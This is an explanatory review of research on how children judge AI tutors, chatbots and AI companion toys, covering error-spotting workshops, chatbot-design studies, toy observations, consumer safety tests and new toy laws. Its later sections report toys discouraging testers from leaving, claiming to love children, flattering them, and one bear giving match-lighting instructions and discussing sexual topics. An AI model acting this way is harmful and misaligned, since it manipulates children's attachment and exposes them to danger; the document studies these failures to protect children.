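When an AI tutor overlooks a child's mistake, it gives no answer that it could mark as uncertain. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children showed Google's Gemini their work in Scratch, a programming language for beginners. The work contained a mistake in 555 of 1,170 classroom cases. Gemini identified 151 of these mistakes clearly and 33 vaguely, and missed the other 371 (67%). It also reported a nonexistent mistake in 48 of the other 615 cases.

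Gemini cannot warn a child about a mistake it misses. A tutor could instead routinely ask children to run their program and check whether it does what they want, such as making the cat on the screen draw a square. This is also a proposal, but it does not depend on the tutor detecting its own errors.

Any warning can do harm if it leads pupils to ignore good help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors checked 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. The tutors found factual errors in only five, including one that gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. They may have missed others, but if those five were the only errors, pupils who ignored one message in ten at random would miss about 361 factually correct messages and avoid half an error on average.

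## Workshops in which children find AI errors or build chatbots

The pupils in Tokyo read that their tutor could make mistakes but never saw it make one. In other studies, researchers showed children wrong answers, asked them to look for errors, or had them build a chatbot and find its faults. If seeing errors teaches children more than being told about them, the children in these studies should afterwards check doubtful answers more often and catch more wrong ones, without rejecting more right ones.

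### Animal facts and aliens

The best-controlled evidence comes from children who were not using AI. For *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) recruited children in parks around San Francisco to play a touchscreen game. In the first experiment, 60 children aged 4 to 6 heard 12 statements about animals from an e-book and judged whether each was right or wrong. Half heard only true statements. The other half heard four false ones, such as "Zebras have red and green stripes", while looking at a picture of an ordinary zebra.

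The next chapter claimed that all zorpies, an invented alien species, have exactly three eyes under their glasses. The screen showed 20 zorpies in dark glasses. Children could take the glasses off one zorpie at a time and, after each one, accept the claim, reject it or check another. Every zorpie had three eyes. Children who had heard only true statements about animals checked 2.2 zorpies on average, and those who had heard some false statements checked 6.6. A few children in the second group checked all 20, but the difference held when the researchers counted anyone who checked more than eight as having checked eight.

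In the second experiment, 62 children aged 4 to 7 heard the statements as search results, each in a different voice. Depending on the group, 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the animal facts were false. The more false statements children had heard, the more zorpies they checked, and the oldest children adjusted their checking the most. With only 12 or 13 children in each group, the evidence for this trend is modest (p = 0.04).

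Most of the children responded to their doubts by checking. In the end, 57 of the 60 children in the first experiment and 58 of the 62 in the second accepted the true claim about zorpies. The four who rejected it in the second experiment had all heard mostly false animal facts, so a very unreliable source may lead a few children to reject true claims too.

The extra checking would have mattered if the claim had been false. If 2 of the 20 zorpies had had a different number of eyes, a child who checked two would have had a 19% chance of finding at least one exception, and a child who checked seven would have had a 59% chance. The children who had heard false statements also did better in a simulation by Orticio and colleagues that used the number of zorpies each child had actually checked.

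Chatbot errors are harder to notice than the errors in these experiments. The false animal facts contradicted both common knowledge and the picture on the screen, and children could test the claim about zorpies with one tap. Orticio and colleagues expect errors that children can't detect to have little effect on their checking. The researchers also didn't include a group that was simply told the e-book contained mistakes, so the experiments show that seeing obvious errors makes children check more than seeing none, but not whether it works better than a warning.

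### Wrong answers from ChatGPT

*Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (Solyst, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops for 26 middle school girls in two science and technology programmes in the eastern United States. Only ten of the girls had heard of ChatGPT. The researchers showed screenshots because adults involved in the programmes had concerns about using ChatGPT live. After an introduction that included an example of gender bias in ChatGPT's answers, each girl judged whether five factual answers, three of them wrong, were correct. The table shows how often the girls accepted the three wrong answers.

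| Wrong answer | 45-minute workshop (14 girls) | 90-minute workshop (12 girls) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long multiplication | 36% | 67% | 51% |
| A list of research papers | 58% | 50% | 55% |
| How to add a line break to a Google Docs comment | 79% | 67% | 73% |
| All three | 57% | 61% | 59% |

The girls often judged an answer by how it looked. They found the Google Docs instructions convincing because the steps were numbered, and the research papers convincing because they had titles and dates. Some girls believed the multiplication because ChatGPT had written out its working, which they took as a sign of care. In the shorter workshop, though, a few girls noticed problems in the working and did the multiplication themselves, and others copied them. This probably explains why that group accepted the wrong answer less often.

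The researchers then revealed the errors. One girl said she had "thought there was no chance it would get a math question wrong." The girls had struggled to name any drawbacks of ChatGPT before this activity, but afterwards they quickly named drawbacks such as the danger of following wrong medical instructions. In the longer workshop, they still went on to suggest using AI to cure cancer and end world hunger.

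Learning about bias had not stopped the girls from accepting wrong facts, but seeing the errors changed how they talked about ChatGPT. This hints that seeing errors works better, but bias and factual error are different problems, and no group received only a warning about factual errors. The girls also did not judge any new answers after the reveal, so the study cannot show whether they became better at spotting mistakes or only more suspicious.

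Children today may start out less trusting. *Inside Middle Schoolers' Take on AI* (Klein, 2025) describes research from Texas Christian University in which middle schoolers were well aware that AI gets facts wrong. But a girl with this general awareness could still follow the wrong instructions for Google Docs, because nothing about how they look would make her doubt them.

### Puzzles that children can check

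Children can find errors more easily when they can work out the right answer themselves. Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *AI just keeps guessing*, a study of 21 children aged 6 to 11 who attended two 90-minute sessions at a summer camp. The children solved puzzles made of coloured grids, in which the player works out a rule from examples of a grid before and after a change, then applies it to a new grid. They then asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to solve the same puzzles and explain its answers. The researchers chose this kind of puzzle because people did well on it and AI systems struggled.

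At first, the children expected the AI to succeed, and one said it "kind of knows everything." They laughed when it failed at puzzles they had found easy. Even children who could not yet read fluently quickly spotted the wrong grids.

The written explanations took more thought to judge. According to one, the AI had made a teal frame and kept the corners white. One boy saw that the drawing was wrong but still found the explanation convincing. A girl in his group pointed out that the corners of a teal frame should be teal.

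Children also drew conclusions about the AI by repeating a request. Two children clicked the button several times, got a different answer each time, and decided that the AI was guessing. Another group saw the second attempt improve and thought the AI was learning, until the third came out worse. A child could use this test at home by asking an AI tutor the same question several times. If the tutor gives three different numbers of moons for Saturn, at least two must be wrong, but three identical answers could also be wrong.

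In the second session, the children typed hints to help the AI. One group reworded its hint several times, until the AI almost solved the puzzle but left out yellow. Dangol and colleagues found that children explained the AI's reasoning in more sophisticated ways when they were trying to help it than when they only watched it fail. But the children helped it in the second session, when they also had more practice.

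In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It*, Dangol describes children moving from believing that AI can do anything to asking what it does well and what it gets wrong. One boy in the study was harsher, calling the AI "stupid" and saying it only "gets lucky." That fairly described its performance on these puzzles, but if he now doubts everything a chatbot says, he has gone from trusting AI too much to trusting it too little. To learn when to believe an AI, children also need to see it succeed, preferably at tasks where they might have expected it to fail.

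### Finding errors in ordinary answers

Children have more trouble spotting errors in sentences than in grids. In *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, Bakhtiari and Girouard of the University of Michigan asked children aged 7 to 14 which of two informants (adults, doctors or chatbots) had made an error in a statement. Older children found the error more often. These are interim results from 149 of a planned 288 responses, and the researchers describe the errors as grammatical, so the improvement with age may reflect reading skill. A child who notices the grammatical error in "Saturn have many moons" might still miss a factual error about the number of moons.

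Some children test a chatbot with questions they can already answer. In *Ask Me Anything* (Vahedian Movahed and Martin, 2025), 63 pupils in first grade or in sixth to eighth grade questioned a chatbot about astronomy, shoes or dinosaurs. One seventh-grader asked how big a T. rex is, already knowing the answer, and trusted the chatbot more when it was right. Preschoolers in the naming experiments judge robots in much the same way. But 37 of the pupils asked no more than three questions, so they had few answers to judge by. Chatbots may also be most reliable on the facts children already know, so a correct answer to a test question doesn't guarantee a correct answer about something obscure.

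A teacher can give the class a shared text to check an AI's answers against. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 children aged 7 to 9 at five American schools turned a favourite toy into a chatbot on a computer. They read *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* as a class and asked their toys about the story. Before a lesson called "AI Mistake Detectives", the software began to alter facts in some replies, such as the number of apples the caterpillar ate. The lesson encouraged children to check the book, repeat their questions, notice how confident the AI sounded and ask it to explain.

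The researchers analysed messages from 68 of the children over the two weeks, and 60 of these children tested their toy's knowledge. Nineteen made at least one false statement to see whether the toy would accept it. One child claimed that the caterpillar had eaten two pears on Wednesday, and the toy replied that it had eaten them on Tuesday. The child then added a rule telling the toy to correct mistaken questions and repeated the false claim.

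Xiao and colleagues also found 58 episodes in which a toy did not behave as a child evidently expected. Thirty-six involved memory or identity, as when a toy got its own name wrong, and only seven involved facts. In all seven, the child corrected the toy or restated the expected answer, and in six the child then tested it again. For example, when a toy said the caterpillar had not eaten on Thursday, a child accused it of lying and asked about other days.

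The children who visibly noticed a factual error did something about it, but the study does not report how many altered facts the children saw, so it can't show what share they caught. The children may have objected more often to a wrong name because they had chosen the name themselves and could check it without a book.

### Children as chatbot designers

The same 76 children were part of a larger study by Ozturk and colleagues, which covered 115 learners and 119 chatbots. The other learners were 24 students aged 10 to 13 at a university summer camp and 15 aged 14 to 18 in an online programme. The participants wrote a purpose, personality and rules for each chatbot, then tested and revised it. They could adjust its transparency as well as its confidence. A chatbot set to low transparency answered without qualification, while one set to high transparency stated, unprompted, what it covered,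 where its information came from and what it was unsure about.

The researchers also planted errors in the chatbot's replies. Each time the chatbot replied, a separate model graded the student's design for clarity, specificity and consistency. If any grade was low, the software rewrote the reply so that it still read smoothly but was wrong. Nothing on the screen revealed this, and the planted errors stopped once the design was good enough.

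This arrangement guarantees that students with vague designs see convincing errors, but it may also wrongly teach students that clear instructions guarantee correct answers. Clear instructions can help a real chatbot, but it may still make mistakes. One middle schooler added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check its information and said this "helped a lot". The student couldn't tell whether the rule might have improved the answers or might have raised the design's grade and so switched off the planted errors.

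The table shows the average final settings, from 1 for low to 3 for high. The sliders started at 2.

| Age of designers | Chatbots | Confidence | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| 10–13 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| 14–18 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Students aged 10 to 13 set their chatbots' confidence about a third of a step higher than those aged 14 to 18 did. The oldest students gave their chatbots more transparency than either younger group did. Ozturk and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because the groups also differed in their lessons, schedules and settings. The 24 students at the camp made all 58 chatbots in the middle row. Chatbots by the same student are likely to be similar, so the evidence for an age difference is weaker than it would be if each chatbot came from a different student.

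The two older groups rated their awareness of AI errors higher after the programme than before it. Yet the middle schoolers still tended to make their chatbots sound sure. They may have thought a chatbot was more reliable if it sounded certain, which would make them vulnerable to confident errors. But at least one of them treated confidence as a style and understood that a chatbot can sound sure and be wrong. This student turned confidence and assertiveness "way up" for a chatbot that was supposed to give wrong answers, and chose medium confidence for a schoolwork chatbot so that it would accept corrections.

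### What children mean by "trustworthy"

Middle schoolers built 34 chatbots for hobbies and entertainment. They designed five to give wrong answers and another five to give nonsense or go off topic. The instructions for one included "Never admit you're wrong". A student who had made a "false GPT" and a "science GPT" called both of them "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well."

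"Trustworthy" here seems to mean that the first chatbot dependably followed its instructions. This is not overtrust in the usual sense, because the student knew that the chatbot's answers were false and had no reason to believe them. A classmate who opened the same chatbot without knowing its purpose could end up believing its false answers. Children who use a company's chatbot are in the classmate's position, since they did not choose its purpose and may assume that it is meant to tell the truth.

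Other children used the word "trust" differently. A teacher described an elementary school pupil who could not trust a chatbot based on the caterpillar story because the character had eaten a whole picnic. This is interpersonal distrust of a greedy character, and the pupil might still have believed what the chatbot said about butterflies. High school students more often wanted a chatbot to explain itself, admit its limits and sound no more confident than its accuracy justified, which comes closest to what calibrated trust requires. The researchers interviewed high schoolers individually and middle schoolers in small groups, but relied on teachers' accounts for the youngest children, so some of these differences may come from how the answers were gathered.

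A child who agrees that a chatbot is trustworthy could therefore mean that it is accurate, that it is nice or that it does its job. The children in Lovato and colleagues' study who called their smart speaker trustworthy could also have meant any of these. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking a child whether she would believe a particular answer, or by letting her choose whether to check it.

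Ozturk and colleagues conclude that middle schoolers trusted their chatbots too much, given how well the chatbots followed their designs, and that high schoolers' trust was closer to how well theirs did. The researchers had an OpenAI model rate 1,568 messages from 61 chatbots built by the two older groups. Only 45% of the messages served the chatbot's stated purpose well enough to pass, and the middle schoolers' hobby chatbots matched their designs least well overall.

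Some students learned from testing how the settings worked together. One high schooler found that a chatbot with high confidence and assertiveness would not accept a correction, whereas one with medium settings would. The student preferred the second, but a chatbot that accepts valid corrections may also accept mistaken ones. The 19 younger children who told their toys false statements were testing for this weakness.

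### More accurate or only more suspicious

A child can catch more errors after a workshop without judging answers more accurately overall. Suppose she assesses 20 answers, half of them wrong. Before the workshop, she accepts 9 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Afterwards, she accepts 6 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones. She catches three more errors but also rejects three more correct answers, so she still judges 13 of the 20 correctly.

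There is some reason to worry about this. Orticio and colleagues cite an analysis of "inoculation" training, which prepares people for misinformation by presenting and refuting weakened versions of misleading arguments. The analysis found no evidence that the training helped people tell true information from false, only that it made them more inclined to call things false.

The workshops with ChatGPT, the puzzles and the talking toys did not measure children's judgements in this way. They had no comparison group that received only a warning, and each involved fewer than 80 children. Their activities combined errors with explanations and group discussion, and the adults plainly hoped the children would become more critical. A child who says at the end that AI makes mistakes may have learned this from the errors or picked up what the adults wanted to hear. Ozturk and colleagues' surveys have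 the same problem, because students rated themselves after lessons on AI errors.

It is also unclear how long any change lasts. The ChatGPT workshops were single sessions, and Solyst and colleagues did not report retesting the girls. Orticio and colleagues measured children's checking only minutes after the false animal facts. In the adult research they cite, the effects of inoculation were gone after 48 hours unless people received immediate reinforcement.

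## Observations and safety tests of AI companion toys

The toys in the caterpillar lessons were characters on a classroom computer whose instructions the children wrote and could change. With an AI companion toy, a company writes the character. The toy speaks aloud, may remember earlier conversations and may call itself the child's friend. A plush toy has no screen for written disclaimers, so a child has to learn about its limits from what it says, the mistakes it makes or an adult.

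The evidence on these toys comes from small observational studies and from adults who tried the toys. It shows more about what the toys say than about what children believe.

### From microphone to voice

AI toys are physical products with voice-based chatbots that connect to the internet, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). A microphone records the child, and software turns the recording into text. A language model, usually on a remote server, writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud in the character's voice.

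Earlier talking toys were more predictable. The doll Hello Barbie's replies came from a set of more than 8,000 recorded lines, as Xiao and colleagues note, so its makers could check every one. A toy that uses a language model generates new sentences, and its makers can test only a sample of them.

The child's words are only part of what the model receives. For each reply, Xiao and colleagues' classroom software gave the model administrators' instructions and safety rules, then the child's description of the toy, then lesson material and reminders to stay in character. It also included the 12 most recent messages and a summary of older ones. The model never received the toy's photograph, so any details it gave about the toy's fur came from the child's description or were made up.

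In a commercial toy, the maker writes the character, and the company that supplies the model adds its own training and rules. A line such as "My favorite number is seven" comes from the script or from text the model generates, and the toy has no favorite number. "I'm only a robot" or "I might be wrong" would be produced the same way. Such a statement may be true, but a child can't assume that the toy reached it by examining itself.

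AI companies may do little to check the characters that toy makers build on their models. The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organization, found more than 20 toys that ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. PIRG then signed up with AI companies as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." and built simulated teddy bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes. Most of the companies asked only for an email address, a credit card and a ticked checkbox.

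### Eight children and three plush toys

In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) observed eight children aged 6 to 11 at the University of Washington in October 2025. Over two sessions, the children played in small groups with Grok, Grem and Gabbo, three plush toys made by Curio. The toys have different personalities but the same underlying AI.

The children first asked the toys their names, birthdays and favourite things, as they might ask a new classmate. Grok said its birthday was August 28 and proposed "a mini rocket party". When a toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed and one, whom the paper calls Ivy, hugged it. In the Amsterdam experiment, an adult would have interrupted here to explain that robots don't have favourite things. Ivy later wanted the toy to be able to call and was disappointed that it had no phone number.

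The toys soon became hard to control. The adults had told the children to say "go to sleep" to end a conversation, but when Elias said "Go to bed", the toy kept talking. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times." When Nina asked Grem for a story, it either stayed silent or asked, "What would you like to do today?" She shook the toy, asked whether it was awake and decided that "this thing does not work." When a toy answered requests for music by sending children to Curio's app, two boys called this advertising.

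Several children then became hostile, calling the toys "ugly", "dumb" and "evil" and joking about throwing one in the ocean. The toys stayed friendly and often apologized. When a boy called Joon said he wanted to kill Grok, the toy misheard this as "killing rocks" and kept playing. Dangol and colleagues think the children went further because nothing they said had any consequences. That is plausible, but every toy was equally agreeable, so the study can't show whether a toy that objected would have calmed them down. The children were also performing for one another, which may have contributed.

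The children were angry that the toys didn't listen, which is different from doubting the toys' facts. A child who wants to throw Grok in the ocean may still believe what it says about dinosaurs. One boy, Logan, even found the toy's knowledge unsettling: "it's weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12."

When Grem disclosed that it could not draw, Logan accepted this and wrote "He cannot draw" on a sticky note, though he wished that it could. But when he accused a toy of being evil and it denied this, he asked, "Is that what an evil person would say?" Logan was at least partly joking, but an adult might also trust a stranger's admission of a weakness more than a claim that made the stranger look good.

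Joon tried to stump the toy with arithmetic, finally asking for "5.2 sixtillion to the power of 5". It replied, "I'm not quite sure what you're asking," and he cheered. The toy was asking for a clearer question, but Joon took its reply as proof that he had found its limit. Because he wanted to stump it, his reaction is weak evidence of how a child who needs an answer would respond to the same words.

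The children also completed comics about things that might go wrong, including one in which a toy tells a story differently the second time. Ivy drew a child who kept asking until the toy got the story right, while Joon had the toy thrown into the ocean and labelled it "bad quality". Asking again works when the child remembers the story, but a child asking about an unfamiliar fact might only keep asking until she hears the answer she expected.

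All eight children belonged to a group that regularly designs technology with adult researchers, so they may have been quicker than most to test and criticize the toys. In UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), Dangol warns parents that such toys will give wrong answers and flatter children excessively, and could manipulate them into attachment. The paper describes plenty of flattery, but the researchers did not count wrong answers or track attachment over time.

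### Children under six

A team at the University of Cambridge filmed 14 young children playing with an AI toy called Gabbo at London children's centres, then interviewed each child and a parent. The university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes the project as the first systematic study of how AI toys may affect development up to age 5. Children hugged and kissed the toy and told it they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek.

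The table shows how Gabbo answered three of them.

| What the child did | What Gabbo replied |
|---|---|
| A 5-year-old said, "I love you" | "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." |
| A 3-year-old said, "I'm sad" | "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." |
| A 3-year-old offered an imaginary present | "I can't open the present" |

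The first reply sounds like a safety rule that ended up in the character's dialogue. It may have been meant to keep the toy from returning the child's affection, but a 5-year-old could hardly work that out and might think she had done something wrong. In the second exchange, the software misheard the child, and the researchers note that its reply may have signalled that the child's sadness did not matter.

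Gabbo's third reply was true, but it spoiled the game. A 3-year-old who hands over an invisible present knows there is nothing to open. She needed Gabbo to pretend with her, but it described its abilities instead.

*A super-duper awesome pet* studied 3- to 5-year-olds by observing their play and interviewing them and their parents. It also found that a generative AI toy struggled with pretend play and with games that included other people. The children were affectionate towards the toy and curious about what it could perceive.

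Neither the Cambridge release nor the Washington paper describes a child asking a toy whether it was alive or whether it could be wrong. Among Xiao and colleagues' 7- to 9-year-olds, 61 of 68 asked who the toy was, and 24 asked about affection or friendship or otherwise tested how the toy felt about them, with questions such as "Do you like me?" and "Do you trust me?" If younger children ask similar questions, a toy that explains its limits only when asked may seldom explain them.

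A child may also learn from a toy without asking it much. A Brookings article describes two children, aged 5 and 6, who put an AI toy they called Gremmy to bed in a doll's bed. Days later, one of them mentioned something Gremmy had taught her. When the battery ran out, the toy told the 5-year-old to find a charger, and he began to search the house. This is one family's experience, but it shows why friendliness and factual trust are hard to separate at home, where the same toy asks for care, gives instructions and teaches facts.

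### What adult testers heard

PIRG's testers talked to four toys for the *Trouble in Toyland 2025* report. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists them as Curio's Grok, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, the robot Miko 3 and a small plastic robot called Robot MINI. The results on attachment, dangerous advice and what the toys or their makers disclosed are the ones relevant to trust.

Some toys acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to go. PIRG writes that two of them "at times discouraged us from leaving" (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). Acting dismayed implies that the toy has feelings and that the child is responsible for them. A child who stays to cheer the toy up is acting as if this were true, even if the toy also says that it is a robot.

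Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations of more than ten minutes, according to The National (2025). PIRG found that the restrictions meant to keep the toys suitable for children varied in quality and could fail entirely.

Calibrated trust would not protect a child from answers such as instructions for lighting a match. These instructions are dangerous partly because they are correct, and a child who rightly believed them would be worse off. A warning that the toy can make mistakes would not address this danger either.

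The National mentions a disclaimer in which Miko's maker says it may share some data. The disclaimer could help a parent decide what a child should tell the toy, but not whether to believe what the toy says.

A day after PIRG published its findings, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling Kumma. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that by December 2025 the bear was on sale again and, when retested, no longer explained how to light matches. The retest is evidence that a maker can remove particular answers once someone exposes them, but it can't show that the toy is safe in untested conversations.

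Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews children's media, says that AI toys switch on at the wrong moment, miss what children say and respond inconsistently. Its risk assessment, which tested Grem, Miko 3 and Bondu, rated the overall risk of AI toys "unacceptable". The children in Washington also complained that toys missed what they said.

Transcripts from adult testers show what a toy can say, but not how often children hear it or how they interpret it. In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, Hinduja (2026) writes that Kumma told "a child" where to find knives and matches, but the conversations were with PIRG's testers. A 4-year-old might never raise the subject, or might lose interest long before the guardrails fail. Children also do things that a tester may not think of, such as handing the toy an imaginary present.

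In OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay says these toys risk "engendering false trust and friendship". The toys' words make that a reasonable worry, but PIRG did not measure trust or friendship in children.

### A machine that also acts as a friend

The clearest example of a toy contradicting itself comes from an adult's conversations. In *I am a Robot but I care*, Barassi describes asking a Miko 3 that arrived in 2022 whether it had feelings. It answered, "No, I don't have feelings, last time I checked I am a Robot". At other times it claimed to love her, to be her best friend, and to dream and care about things.

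Barassi describes the toy robot Miko as emotionally ambivalent, and argues that this ambivalence does more than encourage intimacy. Miko also contrasted itself with objects such as toasters, which it said were not smart, and declared, "Humans get energy from food, I get energy from electricity!" Such lines make being a robot part of the toy's appeal. A child could hear "I am a robot" as a claim to special powers, although Barassi's evidence concerns the toy's script, not children's reactions to it.

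A child can think of a toy as both a machine and a friend, just as she might have an imaginary dragon for a friend. But the toy contradicts itself if it tells her that it has no feelings and also that it loves her. She could resolve this by believing whichever statement she heard last, treating the love as part of a game, deciding that the toy tells lies, or supposing that robots love in their own way. Only treating the love as part of a game leaves her with an accurate view of the toy and no reason to distrust it.

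A child playing with an ordinary teddy bear supplies both sides of the conversation, so she knows that the bear's "I love you" came from her. Jason Yip, a co-author of the Washington study, told UW News that with AI toys "the script has been flipped", because the toy now has an imitation of imagination. An AI toy also answers factual questions, and it uses the same voice for facts and pretend play, so the child has to work out for herself which sentences are pretend. In Xiao and colleagues' study, a toy shark said that it was at work in the Krusty Krab, a cartoon restaurant, and children asked other toys to multiply 16 by 17.

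In the Amsterdam experiments, children trusted a robot less after hearing that it lacked a humanlike mind, but the experiments did not test a toy that says this once and then repeatedly tells the child it loves them. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of 35 studies, concludes that coherent conversation alone is enough to make children treat a chatbot as humanlike, whatever it looks like. If so, everything else the toy says works against a single reminder. The conclusion also weakens van Straten's suggestion that a more mechanical appearance might discourage attachment, at least for toys that talk fluently.

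SSRS reports that in a Common Sense Media survey of 1,004 US parents of children aged 8 or under, most did not want AI toys to act as friends for their children, but nearly one in five did. A toy maker that removed its toys' claims of love would therefore disappoint some customers.

### Laws on toys and on disclosure

Some laws require chatbots to identify themselves, and others take chatbot toys off the market. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

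| Rule | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Makes companion chatbots remind users that they are not human |
| California SB 867 | Law since 10 September 2026; ends 1 January 2031 | Bans making and selling toys that contain companion chatbots |
| New York's chatbot toy law | Signed; starts 22 February 2027 and lasts five years | Bans chatbot toys |
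| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Due to apply from August 2026 under the Act's original timetable | Makes providers tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |

Under SB 243, minors see the reminder every three hours (Nguyễn (2025), in *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI, protect kids and teens*). That interval suits a teenager who spends an evening with a chatbot better than a small child with a toy. A child who talked to a toy for 20 minutes a day would hear one reminder every nine days if the clock ran only during play, and none if it restarted with each session. In September 2026, the governor signed more bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

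CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) summarizes the law as a ban on making, selling or stocking any toy that contains a companion chatbot, meaning an AI system that gives humanlike, adaptive answers and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Earlier versions covered toys for anyone under 18, but *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) reports that the law as passed applies to toys for children under 16. The ban lasts four years and should begin in January 2027. The CalMatters summary mentions makers and sellers but not owners, which suggests that families can keep using toys they already own.

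New York's law also depends on what kind of relationship the software can sustain. GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) distinguishes an AI companion from a bear that only plays a bedtime story when a child squeezes its paw. TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the law covers stuffed animals, dolls and robots that use the internet to hold conversations.

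The EU's disclosure duty does not apply when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that the system is an AI. Most adults would realize that a conversational teddy bear runs on AI, but a 4-year-old might think that it is alive. Under the Act's preamble, providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of their age, which gives toy makers a reason not to rely on the exception. The notice must come by the first interaction, and the article does not require the toy to repeat it.

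California's reminder and the EU's notice both state what the system is, but neither has to mention that its answers may be wrong. "Not human" is also an odd thing to tell a child about a toy rocket, since she already knows that. She may be less sure whether it likes her, misses her or knows what it is talking about.

Supporters of the California ban wanted time to set safety standards. A California State Assembly committee analysis cites findings like PIRG's and the suicide of a 14-year-old who had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot. That death is serious evidence about companion chatbots, but it involved a teenager, not a young child with a toy.

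Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, argues that researchers know very little about AI toys and that a ban will leave them knowing no more in 2031. He points to Kumma as proof that public scrutiny can make toys safer. His argument about research is only partly convincing, because the Cambridge and Washington studies took place outside both states and scientists elsewhere can continue. But long-term studies of children living with these toys will be harder if fewer families buy them. The Kumma case also supports the argument for a ban, because the bear was on sale before anyone outside the company discovered the problem.

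### What toy makers and parents could do

Very little of the advice on AI toys is based on tests, and the rest consists of proposals. PIRG's retest showed that a company could stop its bear from explaining how to light matches. None of the studies of these toys compared two ways of disclosing a limit or checked whether, after a disclosure, a child believed right answers more than wrong ones.

The Cambridge researchers want regulators to limit how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. They also propose clearer privacy policies, safety labels on the box and testing with children before a toy goes on sale. A label would reach the parent who buys the toy, but a 3-year-old who can't read it would still depend on what the toy says.

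Dangol and colleagues suggest that toys should stop when a child wants to stop, which would mean recognizing "go to bed" as well as "go to sleep". They also ask how a toy might set boundaries or "signal discomfort" when a child insults it. Teaching manners here conflicts with being honest about what the toy is, because a toy that says "That hurts my feelings" is claiming to have feelings. It could instead say "I stop playing when someone shouts at me", which sets a boundary and is true if the maker has programmed it that way.

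A maker could apply the same rule to affection and pretend play. A toy might answer "I love you" with "That's a kind thing to say. I'm a talking toy, so I can't love people back, but I can play with you." It might respond to the imaginary present with "Let's pretend I'm opening it. What's inside?" The word "pretend" shows that this is a game without ending it. The toy could drop the character's chatter when it answers a factual question, so that the child can tell the game has stopped. These lines are untested, and the reply to "I love you" might upset some children.

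Xiao and colleagues propose showing children which facts about a toy came from them and which the model invented. In their study, children went back to the settings in only 3 of the 58 episodes in which a toy did something unexpected. Most tried to correct the toy by talking to it, so children would probably not read an explanation in a menu.

The Cambridge team advises parents to keep AI toys in shared rooms, play along, and talk with the child about what the toy says and how the child feels about it. Curio similarly tells parents to watch how a child uses the toy and to have an honest conversation if something feels off (Curio). A seller has an interest in leaving this work to parents, but an adult in the room can do things that the toys in these studies did not, such as noticing that the toy has misheard "I'm sad" and comforting the child.

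A parent can also help a child check facts. If the toy says that Saturn has 146 moons, they could look the number up together and then ask the toy again. Xiao and colleagues suggest questions that would fit here, including "Can it really do what it says?" and whether the child told the toy something or the toy made it up. A 4-year-old may not manage these questions alone, and no study has tested whether asking them with a parent changes what the child believes the next time the toy speaks.
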